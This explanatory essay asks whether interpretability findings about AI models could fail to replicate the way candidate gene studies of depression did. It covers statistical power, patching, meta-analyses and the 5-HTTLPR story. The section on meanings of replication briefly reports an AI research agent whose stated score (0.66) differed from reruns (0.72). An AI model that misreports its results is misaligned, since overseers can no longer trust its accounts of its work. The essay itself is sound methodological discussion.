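# Could interpretability findings repeat the rise and fall of candidate gene studies?

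## What are candidate gene studies and interpretability findings?

A candidate gene study tests whether a few genes, chosen in advance for their presumed biological role, are linked to a trait such as depression. Geneticists published many such studies from the 1990s onwards, but most of the links they reported for complex traits disappeared in much larger samples. Interpretability research, a younger field, tries to explain what happens inside AI models. An interpretability finding is typically a claim about which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour or represent a concept, and how.

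Researchers in both fields face a system with far too many parts to study one by one, so they pick a few that look promising and report a striking link between those parts and something the whole system does. In genetics, it took years to discover that many of these links were false. The best-known example is the serotonin transporter gene. *Candidate genes*, an episode of the podcast Science Fictions, follows research on it from a first depression study in 1996 to a null result in a 2009 meta-analysis. In interpretability, a team might pick one behaviour of one AI model and publish a finding that a handful of components seem to drive it. Will that claim still hold after other people have tried more inputs, models and methods, or will most claims like it turn out to be false?

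Published warnings about interpretability have mostly drawn parallels with brain imaging and psychology. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show a response to human emotions. The paper also points to the reforms that psychologists adopted after their replication crisis.

Nobody seems to have compared interpretability findings to candidate gene studies in print, though two essays come close. Tan (2024), in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, likens using interpretability for AI safety to trying to cure diseases by understanding every gene in the human genome, but the complaint is mainly about cost and speed, not false findings. Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* (2018) draws a lesson for psychiatry from the failed search for single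 genes. It argues that researchers should stop looking for "the ten causes" of depression and learn to deal with very many small ones.

### Genes, cases and controls

A gene is a stretch of DNA that contains the instructions for making a product, usually a protein. Most DNA is the same from person to person, but people differ at millions of places, often by a single letter. Each such place is called a variant, and each version of it is called an allele. A trait is any characteristic that researchers can measure or diagnose, such as height or depression. Some diseases are caused by damage to a single gene, but complex traits depend on many genes and on the environment, so any single variant usually has only a small effect on them.

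Until the mid-2000s researchers had little choice but to pick. Reading one variant in one person cost about half a US dollar at the cheapest, so half a million variants would have cost a quarter of a million dollars per person. A team interested in depression would take a gene with a plausible role in brain chemistry and run a case-control comparison, which sets people who have the diagnosis (cases) against people who do not (controls). Here is an invented result for an allele called S:

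| | Carry S | Do not carry S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Controls | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The odds of carrying S are 1.5 to 1 among the cases (60/40) and about 0.82 to 1 among the controls (45/55), so the odds ratio is about 1.8. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is the probability of a gap at least this wide if S had no link with depression. By convention, a p-value under 0.05 counts as statistically significant, so a team could publish this result.

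A study's statistical power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, which the p-value doesn't measure. Suppose that 52% of all people with depression carry S, compared with 50% of everyone else. A study with 100 cases and 100 controls would reach significance about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if S were equally common in both groups. To reach 80% power, the usual target, the study would need roughly 9,800 cases and as many controls. Low power also raises the false discovery rate, the share of reported positive findings that are false, because studies detect fewer real effects but produce just as many false positives.

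A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, tests variants across the whole genome instead of in genes chosen in advance. It typically uses hundreds of thousands of markers, which stand in for nearby variants. At the 0.05 threshold, testing 500,000 variants with no effect would produce about 25,000 false positives, so geneticists usually require a p-value below 0.00000005. Detecting small effects at that threshold requires very large samples. Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait* (2018) mentions an insomnia study with more than a million people, and reports that even the strongest links in such studies were surprisingly weak.

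### Inside a transformer

The AI models that interpretability researchers study today are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the standard account. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block does further computing on each token separately, and both add their output to a running total:

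hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is a token's vector after layer l, aₗ is what the attention heads added and fₗ is what the feed-forward block added. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate numbers the model computes are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

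A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations said to stand for a concept. Given the word "dog", a model may have active features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A researcher who already has a concept in mind can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the concept from the activations. For "animal", the researcher trains the probe on activations for sentences about animals and sentences about other things, then tests whether it sorts new sentences correctly. A good score shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, as Méloux and colleagues point out. The score also means little without a chance baseline, the result that the same method gives where there is nothing to find, for example in a model with random weights.

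To study a model without choosing concepts first, a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. There can be far more features in the set than neurons, the individual units whose activations the SAE rewrites. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a one-layer model in which 512 neurons could encode tens of thousands of features. A person or another language model then names a feature based on the text that activates it. The difference between probes and SAEs is a little like that between candidate gene studies and GWAS, because only probes and candidate gene studies start from a chosen target. The comparison is loose, though, because an SAE has no equivalent of the genome-wide threshold, and its features are named after the SAE has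 learned them.

Features describe what a model represents. A circuit is a small subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. The textbook example has two attention heads. Suppose a passage contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off at "Mr D". The first head has added to the vector for the earlier "urs" the information that "D" came before it. The second head, in a later layer, uses this information to raise the score for "urs" as the next token. Other published circuits are bigger. For example, researchers credit 26 heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with picking out the indirect object of a sentence.

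### One prompt through a patching experiment

Researchers interfere with components to learn which ones matter. Ablation removes a component's activation, for instance by setting it to zero. Patching replaces it with the component's activation from another input. Rai and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompt "The capital city of France is", which a competent model completes with "Paris", and a second prompt that swaps France for Italy and leads to "Rome". Suppose researchers suspect that a single attention head in a middle layer matters. The numbers below are invented, and the measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Researchers often prefer this difference to the logit for "Paris" alone because a component that raises both logits equally doesn't change it.

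| Run | Prompt | The head's activation | "Paris" minus "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | France | its own | +4 |
| Corrupt | Italy | its own | −4 |
| Patch | Italy | copied from the clean run | +2 |
| Ablation | France | set to zero | +3 |

The researcher first runs the France prompt and stores every activation, then runs the Italy prompt. In the patch run, the prompt is still about Italy, but the researcher replaces the activation of the head being tested with the one stored from the France run and lets all the later layers recompute. The result moves from −4 to +2, which is six of the eight points that separate the two ordinary runs, so patching this one head restores 75% of the effect. The head looks like the place where the model retrieves the capital.

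The ablation run makes the same head look minor, since setting it to zero lowers the score by only one point. Both results can be right, because another head may contribute little in normal operation and more when the first one is missing. In that case, the first head is enough to restore most of the "Paris" output, but the model can do without it. Méloux and colleagues cite experiments in which ablating components that had looked causally important did not change the behaviour, because redundant pathways also produced it. An analysis can therefore identify a real causal pathway and miss the others, a problem that *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists among the field's limitations.

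The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the head's output. A head may never output zero in ordinary use, so a drop in performance after zero ablation could come from giving later layers inputs that never occurred in training. Using the head's average activation instead only partly solves this, because the average can also be unlike any activation the head usually produces. For example, if the usual activations lie on a circle, their average is in the middle of it.

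Once researchers have a set of components, called a circuit, they test it as a whole. They ablate everything else in the model and measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is how well it alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. If the full model gives +4 and the circuit alone gives +3.6, its faithfulness is 90%. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* also tests whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit and whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. Of the six circuits it tests, those deliberately built into models fit these criteria, while those discovered in trained models fit them to varying degrees.

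Even a perfectly faithful circuit doesn't establish what its parts do. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a web guide to standards of evidence in the field, separates a component's identity from its role. The patch run above supports the claim that the head takes part in producing "Paris". Calling it a "capital-lookup head" is a further claim, which needs evidence that the head does this job for other countries and doesn't also do several unrelated jobs. According to the guide, most papers move from the first kind of claim to the second within a sentence. When findings are later reassessed, a patching result can therefore hold up even if its label turns out to be wrong.

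### Four meanings of replication

Researchers use the word "replication" for at least four different checks, and a finding can pass one and fail another.

The simplest check on a finding is to rerun the original code on the original model and see whether the numbers match. Often they don't, or the code produces no result. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tests an automated evaluator on interpretability projects, some by people and some by AI research agents. Many runs failed because of missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape. In one agent's project, on how a model predicts acronyms, the circuit from the rerun overlapped with the reported one, but a score the agent had reported as 0.66 came out at 0.72 on all three attempts. The equivalent in genetics is to repeat the statistical analysis on the original data file. Getting the same result would confirm the arithmetic but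 wouldn't make the reported link between a gene and depression any more certain.

**Reanalysing the same model with other defensible choices.** A second analyst might set the Paris head to its average instead of zero, measure probabilities instead of logits, or use a different cut-off for which heads belong in the circuit. In genetics, the analyst might use a different threshold for depression. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of such choices and reports how much the conclusion changes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) uses methods from psychology to vary seven kinds of choice in this way, and concludes that circuit evidence does not hold up when they are varied. Pre-registration, which means fixing and time-stamping hypotheses, methods and pass marks before seeing the results, stops an analyst from picking whichever combination gives the result they want. It cannot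 resolve non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.

**Testing new inputs.** This means checking whether the Paris head also matters for Peru, or when the question is in French. The test is held-out if the new prompts played no part in forming the claim, and the same term applies to tasks and models. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends a weaker version, bootstrap resampling, as routine: draw many random samples from the existing pool of prompts, with repeats allowed, search for the circuit again in each, and report how much it varies. A circuit that changes from sample to sample is already doubtful, and even a stable one may still fail on prompts unlike any in the pool. The genetic counterpart to testing new inputs is recruiting new cases and controls, which is what geneticists ordinarily mean by replication.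 Many candidate gene findings failed this check.

**Testing other models.** Rai and colleagues use "universality" for the question of whether similar features and circuits appear in different models. They note that much of the early work used toy or small models, so its value for large ones depends on the answer. This check is harder to define than the others because heads have no shared numbering across models, so a researcher has to say beforehand what would count as the same mechanism in a different model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several kinds of correspondence that might serve. If the original claim was only about the original model, a failure in another model need not count against it. Similarly, an allele may raise the risk of a disease in one population but be too rare in people of a different ancestry for geneticists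 to tell whether it does so there.

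## How did candidate gene findings rise and fall?

The serotonin transporter is a protein that carries serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers, back into the cells that released it. Prozac and similar antidepressants work by blocking this protein. In 1996 geneticists reported that a stretch of DNA controlling the transporter's gene comes in a short and a long version, and that the short version was more common in people with mood disorders. They named the stretch 5-HTTLPR, for serotonin-transporter-linked polymorphic region. It became the most studied variant in psychiatry, and the dispute about it included nearly every argument for and against candidate genes.

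### A reasonable place to look

5-HTTLPR lies in the serotonin transporter gene's promoter, the region that helps set how much of the protein a cell makes. Lesch and colleagues (1996), in *Association of anxiety-related traits with a polymorphism in the serotonin transporter gene*, showed in cultured cells that the short allele makes the gene less active, so that the cells produce less transporter and take up less serotonin. They also used personality scores from two samples totalling 505 people to estimate that the variant accounted for 3 to 4% of the variation in anxiety-related traits, a very large effect by the standards of later GWAS.

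*A novel functional polymorphism within the promoter of the serotonin transporter gene* (Collier, Stöber and colleagues, 1996) compared 454 patients with depression or bipolar disorder with 570 controls. The short allele was more common among patients than controls in all three recruitment cities: 50% against 45% in London, 45% against 43% in Milan and 47% against 40% in Würzburg. None of these differences was significant on its own, but together they gave an odds ratio of 1.23 and a p-value of 0.03. Collier and colleagues said the finding still needed replication. A minireview the next year, *Association between the serotonin transporter gene and affective disorder*, already described the 1996 studies as having "demonstrated" an association.

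It was a sensible variant to test. Drugs that act on the transporter relieve depression, and the short allele measurably affected the gene. The difference in length was also big enough for an ordinary laboratory to detect. Even the researchers who later refuted the depression findings called the early candidates defensible.

### Counting the replications

By the early 2000s, researchers had reported hundreds of such links for common diseases, and a few had begun to check how many could be replicated. In 2001, one team pooled 370 studies of 36 associations and found that the first study of an association often suggested a stronger effect than later studies did. The first result also correlated only modestly with later ones.

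*A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) counted more than 600 reported links between common variants and disease. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times, and only six had replicated consistently. But well over half of the other 160 had been found again at least once, so supporters of most of these candidates could point to a second positive study.

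In 2003 some of the same researchers examined 25 associations more closely, using 301 published studies. If none of the 25 had been real, the probability of seeing so many successful replications would have been below 1 in 100 trillion, and the researchers thought publication bias could not reasonably explain the excess. Most of the excess came from 11 associations. For eight of those, the pooled follow-up studies confirmed the original report, usually with a modest effect.

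Six out of 166 is under 4%, while eight out of 25 is about a third. The two reviews covered different associations and also applied different standards. A real but small effect will miss significance in most small studies, so it looks inconsistent when a reviewer counts successes and failures and may become clear only when someone pools the data. In 2003, then, mixed results could mean that a finding was false or that the studies were too small to detect it reliably. The researchers recommended larger samples, but many psychiatric geneticists took a different approach.

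### Only under stress

Studies found a direct link between the short allele and depression in some samples but not in others. *Influence of Life Stress on Depression* (Caspi et al., 2003) suggested that this might be because the allele matters only in people who have been through hard times. This is a gene-by-environment interaction, in which the effect of a gene depends on a person's circumstances. Some experimental evidence supported the idea. Mice with a disrupted transporter gene were more fearful than normal mice, but only under stress. Monkeys with the short allele had lower serotonin function if they had grown up in stressful conditions. In people with the allele, the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, responded more strongly to frightening stimuli.

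Caspi and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 847 participants in the Dunedin study, which had followed 1,037 New Zealand children since the age of three. At 26, the participants reported which of 14 kinds of stressful event they had experienced since turning 21, such as trouble with work, money, housing, health or relationships. Interviewers assessed them for depression in the past year. Genotype alone made no significant difference to depression. But among people with four or more stressful events, 33% of those with at least one short allele had been depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long alleles.

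That is about 30 of 91 people against 5 of 29. Five more cases among the 29 would have erased the gap, and a simple test of this comparison alone gives a p-value of about 0.1. The paper's claim was based instead on regressions across the whole sample, which tested whether each extra event raised the risk of depression more in people with the short allele. The p-values for the interaction were 0.02 for self-reported symptoms, 0.056 for a diagnosis of depression and 0.05 for suicidal thoughts or attempts. When someone who knew the participant well reported the symptoms instead, the p-value was below 0.01. All of these measures came from the same few hundred people, so they were not independent confirmations.

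The paper was more careful than its reputation suggests. It tested whether events after the age of 21 interacted with the allele to "predict" depression at 18 or 21, which they should not do if stress was the cause. They didn't. The paper also cautioned that it was too early to discuss clinical uses without replication. However, it offered the interaction as a general explanation for failed replications, because a gene may appear to matter in one sample and not in another if the people in them have been exposed to different risks. After that, researchers could always attribute a null result to the sample having experienced the wrong kind or amount of stress.

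By July 2018 the paper had more than 8,000 citations. Science Fictions links to articles in The Atlantic, Wired and The New York Times on "orchid genes", variants said to make people do poorly in bad conditions and thrive in good ones. Many researchers moved from studying direct effects to studying interactions, but mostly kept testing the same variants.

### Which replications count?

The first failed replication came out in 2005, according to Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019). Defenders of the interaction blamed poor measurement. They listed the human studies published by summer 2009 and noted that almost all the null results relied on short stress questionnaires, whereas studies that used interviews or objective records usually found the interaction.

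Their list also supports a less favourable reading. Of the 24 studies on general life events, the 16 that reported the interaction had a median sample of about 530 people, compared with about 1,260 for the eight that did not. Interviews are expensive, so big studies tend to use questionnaires. The list therefore cannot show whether the null studies missed a real interaction because they measured stress badly, or were large enough to correctly find none. The positive studies also found different patterns. In some, one short allele was enough to raise the risk, while in others it took two. In a few, the effect appeared only in women.

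Meta-analyses disagreed about the interaction. *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction* (Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues, 2018) describes four earlier ones. Munafò and colleagues and Risch and colleagues found no support for the interaction, but Karg and colleagues and Sharpley and colleagues reported strong evidence for it. The table also includes the 2018 analysis.

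| Meta-analysis | What it combined | People | Support for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munafò and colleagues | Five published studies closely comparable to the original | 2,999 | No |
| Risch and colleagues | Individual data from 10 published studies, analysed with one model | 14,250 | No |
| Karg and colleagues | Published results of 56 studies | 40,749 | Yes |
| Sharpley and colleagues | Published results of 81 studies | 54,996 | Yes |
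| Culverhouse and colleagues | New analyses of 31 datasets, all using the same code | 38,802 | No |

The two positive meta-analyses were the largest of the first four, but they combined p-values from very different studies. Critics objected that a study could count as support even if its effect ran in the opposite direction, and that some of the outcomes weren't depression. Supporters thought the two null analyses had left out too much relevant work. *Triangulating meta-analyses* (Taylor and Munafò, 2016) used this dispute to show how strongly the result of a meta-analysis can depend on the analysts' choices.

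### Same code, 38,802 people

Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues (2013) tried to set those choices in advance by publishing their plan, *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*, before the analysis began. They invited groups that had already published on the question and others with suitable unpublished data. Each group then ran the same script on its own dataset.

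Moffitt and Caspi (2014), in *Bias in a protocol for a meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*, objected to two features of Culverhouse and colleagues' protocol. It excluded studies with fewer than 300 people, although a small study may measure stress very carefully. It also included lifetime depression as an outcome, which makes it hard to know whether the stress or the depression came first. Culverhouse's team kept both features. They argued that small studies are more prone to publication bias and tend to exaggerate even real effects, and they ran additional analyses limited to data in which the order of events was known.

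They found no robust interaction in any subgroup or under any definition. Sex and stress were positive controls, known effects that a sound analysis should detect. In the analysis of childhood maltreatment and lifetime depression, their p-values were about 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁸, while the p-value for the interaction was 0.49. Two analyses of young adults had p-values below 0.05 in the predicted direction, but they included only 583 and 1,142 people, and a single study accounted for most of the result. In both analyses, stress seemed to protect people from depression, so the positive control had failed. The few results that favoured the hypothesis all used lifetime depression, the outcome that Moffitt and Caspi had wanted to drop.

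The researchers also estimated what would happen if they added the 2003 data to the relevant analyses, and the interaction still wasn't significant. Some of the groups they invited had declined to take part, and the researchers did not rule out a modest effect in particular circumstances. But they could exclude the strong, general effect that had made the 2003 paper famous.

### Other variants in the same gene

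Another defence was that researchers had picked the right genes but the wrong variants. If serotonin matters in depression, some other variant in the transporter gene might affect risk even if 5-HTTLPR does not. The early studies usually tested one or two variants per gene, so this was a fair point, and GWAS made it possible to check this.

*The Genetics of Major Depression* (Flint and Kendler, 2014) found more than 1,500 papers on genetic association and depression, covering almost 200 genes. It compared the candidates with the GWAS of the time. One GWAS had tested 92 variants in 57 candidate genes and found two with p-values below 0.05, when about four were expected by chance. Another had tested 180 candidate genes and found nothing significant after correcting for the number of tests.

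Flint and Kendler also looked at 26 genes that had been meta-analyzed. Seven had at least one significant result, and the average odds ratio in the significant meta-analyses was 1.35. The largest depression GWAS then available had more than 80% power to detect even an odds ratio of 1.2, yet none of these variants had shown up in GWAS. Flint and Kendler concluded that the positive results were probably false. But since thousands of variants probably contribute to depression, they thought some of the candidate genes might well be involved, with effects much smaller than anyone had claimed.

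### The 2019 test of 18 genes

A team at the University of Colorado Boulder, led by Richard Border and Matthew Keller, ran the most thorough test. They searched the literature from 1991 to 2016 for genes that had appeared in at least ten papers on depression, and found 18. 5-HTTLPR alone appeared in 38% of the studies. For 16 of the genes, most of the work had focused on a single variant.

The team pre-registered its analyses and ran them on subsamples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. According to CU Boulder's *Do 'depression genes' exist?*, the data came from UK Biobank, 23andMe and the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, and covered about 620,000 people in all. 5-HTTLPR is a repeated sequence that the large studies had not measured directly, and defenders had argued that GWAS might be missing its effect for this reason. Border and colleagues therefore inferred each UK Biobank participant's version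 from neighbouring variants, a method they estimated to be right at least about 92% of the time.

They then ran a multiverse analysis covering several definitions of depression, several kinds of trauma and hardship, and two ways of modelling an interaction. They set the significance threshold at about 0.003, which is 0.05 divided by the 16 variants. This was roughly 60,000 times looser than the usual GWAS threshold and did not correct for the many ways they had tested each variant. There were about 640 tests of individual variants, so around two should have passed by chance, and one did. It involved a variant in COMT, a gene that helps break down dopamine, and each copy was associated with current depression scores less than 2% lower. Detecting an effect that small would normally take more than 100,000 people.

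None of the interactions passed. Childhood trauma raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by about 66%, but 5-HTTLPR made no detectable difference to that increase (interaction odds ratio 0.99, p = 0.92).

**Could bad measurements have hidden the effect?** Critics often say that large studies sacrifice data quality for sample size, and UK Biobank did have weaknesses. Its questionnaire left out one of the nine standard symptoms of depression, and 59% of participants counted as having experienced trauma in adulthood, an unusually high figure. Border and colleagues tested this objection with a simulation. They started with the smallest effect that a study of 1,000 people would have a 50% chance of detecting, and treated it as a lower bound on the effects that candidate gene studies could have detected. They then added errors to the simulated data. Even if a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses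 and half of the trauma records, a sample the size of UK Biobank would have detected the effect almost every time.

The simulation does not rule out much smaller effects. But the original studies could not have detected those reliably, so a tiny real effect would not make their results credible.

**Did any of the genes matter?** The team also tested the common variants across each whole gene. Only DRD2, which encodes a dopamine receptor, was significantly linked to depression, and only in the consortium's data. That link (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷) remained significant after correcting for all 19,000 or so genes in the genome. DRD2 had no significant link with any depression measure in UK Biobank, even though the genetic influences on depression in the two datasets overlapped strongly. Border and colleagues could not explain the difference. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with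 depression than other genes.

To check whether a real finding would have replicated, the team took the 16 strongest locations from the consortium's GWAS and tested them in UK Biobank. Three replicated. Real effects on depression are so small that the median power of these tests was 14%, so the team expected between two and seven successes. Three was therefore consistent with most or all of the 16 being real.

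Low statistical power cannot explain why Border and colleagues failed to detect candidate gene effects as large as the literature typically claimed. Their study would have had more than 99.99% power to detect such effects, even at the strict GWAS threshold. The paper, which Slate Star Codex called "a massacre", concluded that the earlier findings for all 18 genes were false positives and that depression researchers should abandon these hypotheses.

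### Candidates that held up

Some candidate gene findings replicated. The best-known involves APOE, which encodes a protein that transports fats. In 1993 researchers linked one version of the gene, ε4, to late-onset Alzheimer's disease, and later studies, including GWAS, have confirmed the link. In people of European ancestry, one copy of ε4 raises the risk roughly threefold, and two copies raise it about tenfold or more. That effect is large enough that a study of 100 patients and 100 controls would almost always detect it. Researchers also had genetic evidence for choosing APOE, in addition to biological reasoning, because earlier studies of affected families had linked the disease to the region of chromosome 19 that contains the gene.

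Some smaller effects have held up too. The 25 associations examined in 2003 included a variant in PPARG for type 2 diabetes and one in CTLA4 for type 1 diabetes, and GWAS later confirmed the role of both genes. GWAS also supported DRD2 in schizophrenia, although many genes that nobody had proposed as candidates had stronger links. So biological plausibility sometimes led researchers to the right gene, but the false candidates were plausible too, and researchers could only tell them apart with larger samples.

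### Papers after the refutation

Researchers kept publishing candidate gene studies of depression after the evidence turned against them. According to Keller, quoted by CU Boulder, geneticists had known for years that the approach was flawed, but researchers in other fields, including psychology, continued to publish small studies. Border and colleagues found no decline in the popularity of the old candidate genes. In 2020, the year after their paper, a search of the PubMed database for COMT still turned up 269 publications.

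Some later work revived the interaction by adding a condition. Delli Colli, Borgi and colleagues (2022), in *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, acknowledged that one of the largest meta-analyses had found no interaction, and proposed that the missing factor was time. They pooled 22 studies with 27,383 participants and reported an odds ratio of 1.14 for the interaction. When they split the studies by type of stress, the interaction was significant only for chronic stress, with an odds ratio of 1.43. This is much like the argument of 2003, except that the duration of stress, rather than stress itself, is now supposed to explain the inconsistent results. They also relied on published estimates, including those of Caspi and colleagues, and excluded studies that did not report the necessary figures. Selective reporting could therefore have affected their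 result, a problem Culverhouse and colleagues had tried to prevent by rerunning every analysis and including unpublished data.

Researchers in related fields have kept using the approach. A 2023 systematic review, *Candidate gene-environment interactions in substance abuse*, covered 44 articles, 13 of them on 5-HTTLPR. According to *Genetics and Neurobiology of Treatment-Resistant Depression*, a 2025 review, most genetic studies of the condition still test candidate genes. The review mentions their small samples but also credits them with identifying several genes of interest.

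*Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (Chmiel and Kopańska, June 2026) again reviewed interactions involving 5-HTTLPR and other familiar candidates, this time with exercise. The results were mixed and usually appeared only in particular groups, such as one sex or people with a history of stress. Chmiel and Kopańska noted that few had replicated. The link between exercise and less depression was much more consistent, including in studies that used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants across the genome.

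Another 2026 paper, *Insights into neuroscience from the representative birth cohort samples of a multidisciplinary longitudinal study*, describes 5-HTTLPR as "almost a notorious gene variation" and acknowledges that the main findings have been hard to replicate. It still argues that the number of significant results suggests the variant has an important, fundamental function in the brain. That number is weak evidence if positive results were much more likely to be published than null ones, as a 2011 review by Duncan and Keller indicated.

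## Why did the false findings look convincing, and what stopped them?

Most published candidate gene findings had passed the usual statistical test, a p-value below 0.05. The chance that such a finding is false also depends on the study's power and on how likely the hypothesis was to begin with, so passing the test does not mean a 95% chance that the finding is right, though it is easy to misread it that way. In candidate gene research, statistical power and the initial likelihood of the hypotheses were both low, and the way researchers analysed and published their results hid the consequences.

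### How a 5% threshold can produce 98% false findings

Suppose researchers test a large number of hypotheses. The prior is the share of those hypotheses that are true. Alpha (α) is the significance threshold, which is also the probability that a test comes out significant when there is nothing to find. Positive results then come from two sources:

false positives = α × (1 − prior)

true positives = power × prior

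The false discovery rate is the first as a share of the total:

false discovery rate = α(1 − prior) / [α(1 − prior) + power × prior]

Duncan and Keller (2011), in *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years of Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction*, suggest that a prior of 1% and power of 10% may be realistic for that research. Out of 10,000 such hypotheses, 100 would be true and the studies would detect 10 of them. About 495 of the 9,900 false hypotheses would also come out significant at α = 0.05. So 495 of the 505 positive findings, or 98%, would be false. With a more optimistic prior of 5% and power of 55%, the figure is 63%.

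Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009) assume in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies* that about 1 in 100,000 variants is linked to any given trait. A GWAS that tests a million variants would then include 10 real links, and with 80% power it would detect eight. At α = 5 × 10⁻⁸, it would also produce an average of 0.05 false positives, or one in every 20 such studies. Although the prior is a thousand times lower than in the candidate gene example, the false discovery rate is only about 0.6% (0.05 / 8.05) because the threshold is a million times stricter.

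Both calculations assume unbiased data, one test per hypothesis and publication of every result. Candidate gene research met none of these conditions, so its false discovery rate may have been higher than the rate calculated from its prior and power. The formula would also apply to interpretability findings if anyone could estimate its three inputs.

### Good stories, poor guesses

Psychiatric researchers mostly chose genes involved in neurotransmitters or in the action of known drugs. Duncan, Pollastri and Smoller (2014), in *Mind the Gap*, observe that the results fitted into a coherent framework with the rest of neurobiology. This made positive findings easier to believe. But this fit was not independent evidence, because researchers had picked the genes to match the framework.

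One team estimated in 2003 that about 95% of positive candidate gene findings were false. Duncan and Keller use that figure to calculate a prior of 0.3% to 3%, depending on the studies' power. They suspect the prior for interactions is lower, because the researcher has to guess the right environment as well as the right variant.

GWAS later showed that the guesses had been far off. Researchers had usually looked in exons, the parts of a gene that carry the instructions for its product. Of 531 variants with especially strong GWAS support across medical and psychiatric traits, only 11% were in exons, while 45% were in introns, the stretches between exons, and 43% were between genes.

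### Small samples, inflated effects

Duncan and Keller searched for every study of candidate gene-by-environment interactions in psychiatry published from 2000 to 2009. They found 103 studies in 98 articles, with a median sample of 345 people. A study of that size has less than 10% power to detect an interaction that explains 0.1% of the variation in an outcome, which is a respectable effect for a single variant by GWAS standards. Detecting an interaction ten times as strong with 80% power would take about 600 people. Interactions are also harder to detect than direct effects because few people have both an extreme genotype and an extreme environment.

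Small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect, a bias known as the winner's curse. At 10% power, the true effect is only about 0.65 standard errors, but an estimate must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, so every significant estimate is at least three times the size of the true effect. A researcher might mistakenly think that an effect must be large because such a small study detected it. A second team that relies on the published estimate will recruit too few people, and when it finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the original finding was false or just exaggerated.

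The winner's curse affects GWAS too. In *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse on estimates from Mendelian randomization*, researchers randomly split UK Biobank data into thirds 100 times, each time treating one third as a new GWAS of body mass index. Some variants seemed to have up to five times their average effect in the runs where they passed the genome-wide threshold. The inflation was below 25% for variants whose smallest p-value in any run was 10⁻¹³ or lower. *The projack* re-examines ten markers from a psoriasis GWAS of 2,750 people. In a replication sample of 10,000, all ten had weaker effects than in the original study.

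### Many routes to a positive result

A team that tests ten independent outcomes at the 0.05 threshold has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Besides choosing among outcomes, candidate gene researchers could count one copy of an allele as risky or require two, add or drop control variables, or look only at women. Duncan and Keller found examples of all these kinds of choices in studies said to support the 5-HTTLPR interaction. They also point out that taking the logarithm of the outcome can make an interaction disappear.

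Researchers had just as much freedom when they tried to replicate findings. Kraft and colleagues describe teams "moving the goalposts" by testing several variants in the same gene and counting any significant one as a replication. For example, researchers linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia in Irish families, and other European studies then "confirmed" the link, but with different risk alleles. Duncan and Keller cite simulations in which loose definitions of replication pushed the false positive rate as high as 96%, so a gene with no effect could still collect many apparent replications.

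Duncan and Keller use the same point to explain why meta-analyses of 5-HTTLPR disagreed. A direct replication tests the original outcome, variant, stressor and statistical model, whereas an indirect one changes at least one of them. The favourable 56-study meta-analysis included many indirect replications, among them studies of people with hip fractures. Eleven of the 56 studies included only people who had experienced the stressful event, so they could not test whether the allele mattered more with stress than without it. Duncan and Keller conclude that direct replications mostly failed and indirect ones mostly succeeded. If the interaction were real, direct replications should have been more likely to find it than indirect ones.

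According to the favourable meta-analysis, overturning its result would take 14 unpublished null studies for every published one, which seems implausibly many. Duncan and Keller replied that the missing items were unpublished analyses, and one dataset allows many of those. According to Duncan and colleagues, a New Zealand team that tried to replicate the 2003 study in a very similar group of people ran 104 regression models and found no support for the interaction. A team that ran as many models and reported only its best one could easily have published a positive result.

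### The missing null results

Duncan and Keller also compared the first report of each interaction with later attempts to replicate it. They counted only close replications, which had the same variant, genetic model, outcome and sex, and a comparable environment. Of the 47 first reports, 45 were positive (96%), compared with 10 of the 37 replication attempts (27%). Because some interactions had been tested repeatedly, they also repeated the analysis with only the first replication attempt for each, and two of nine were positive.

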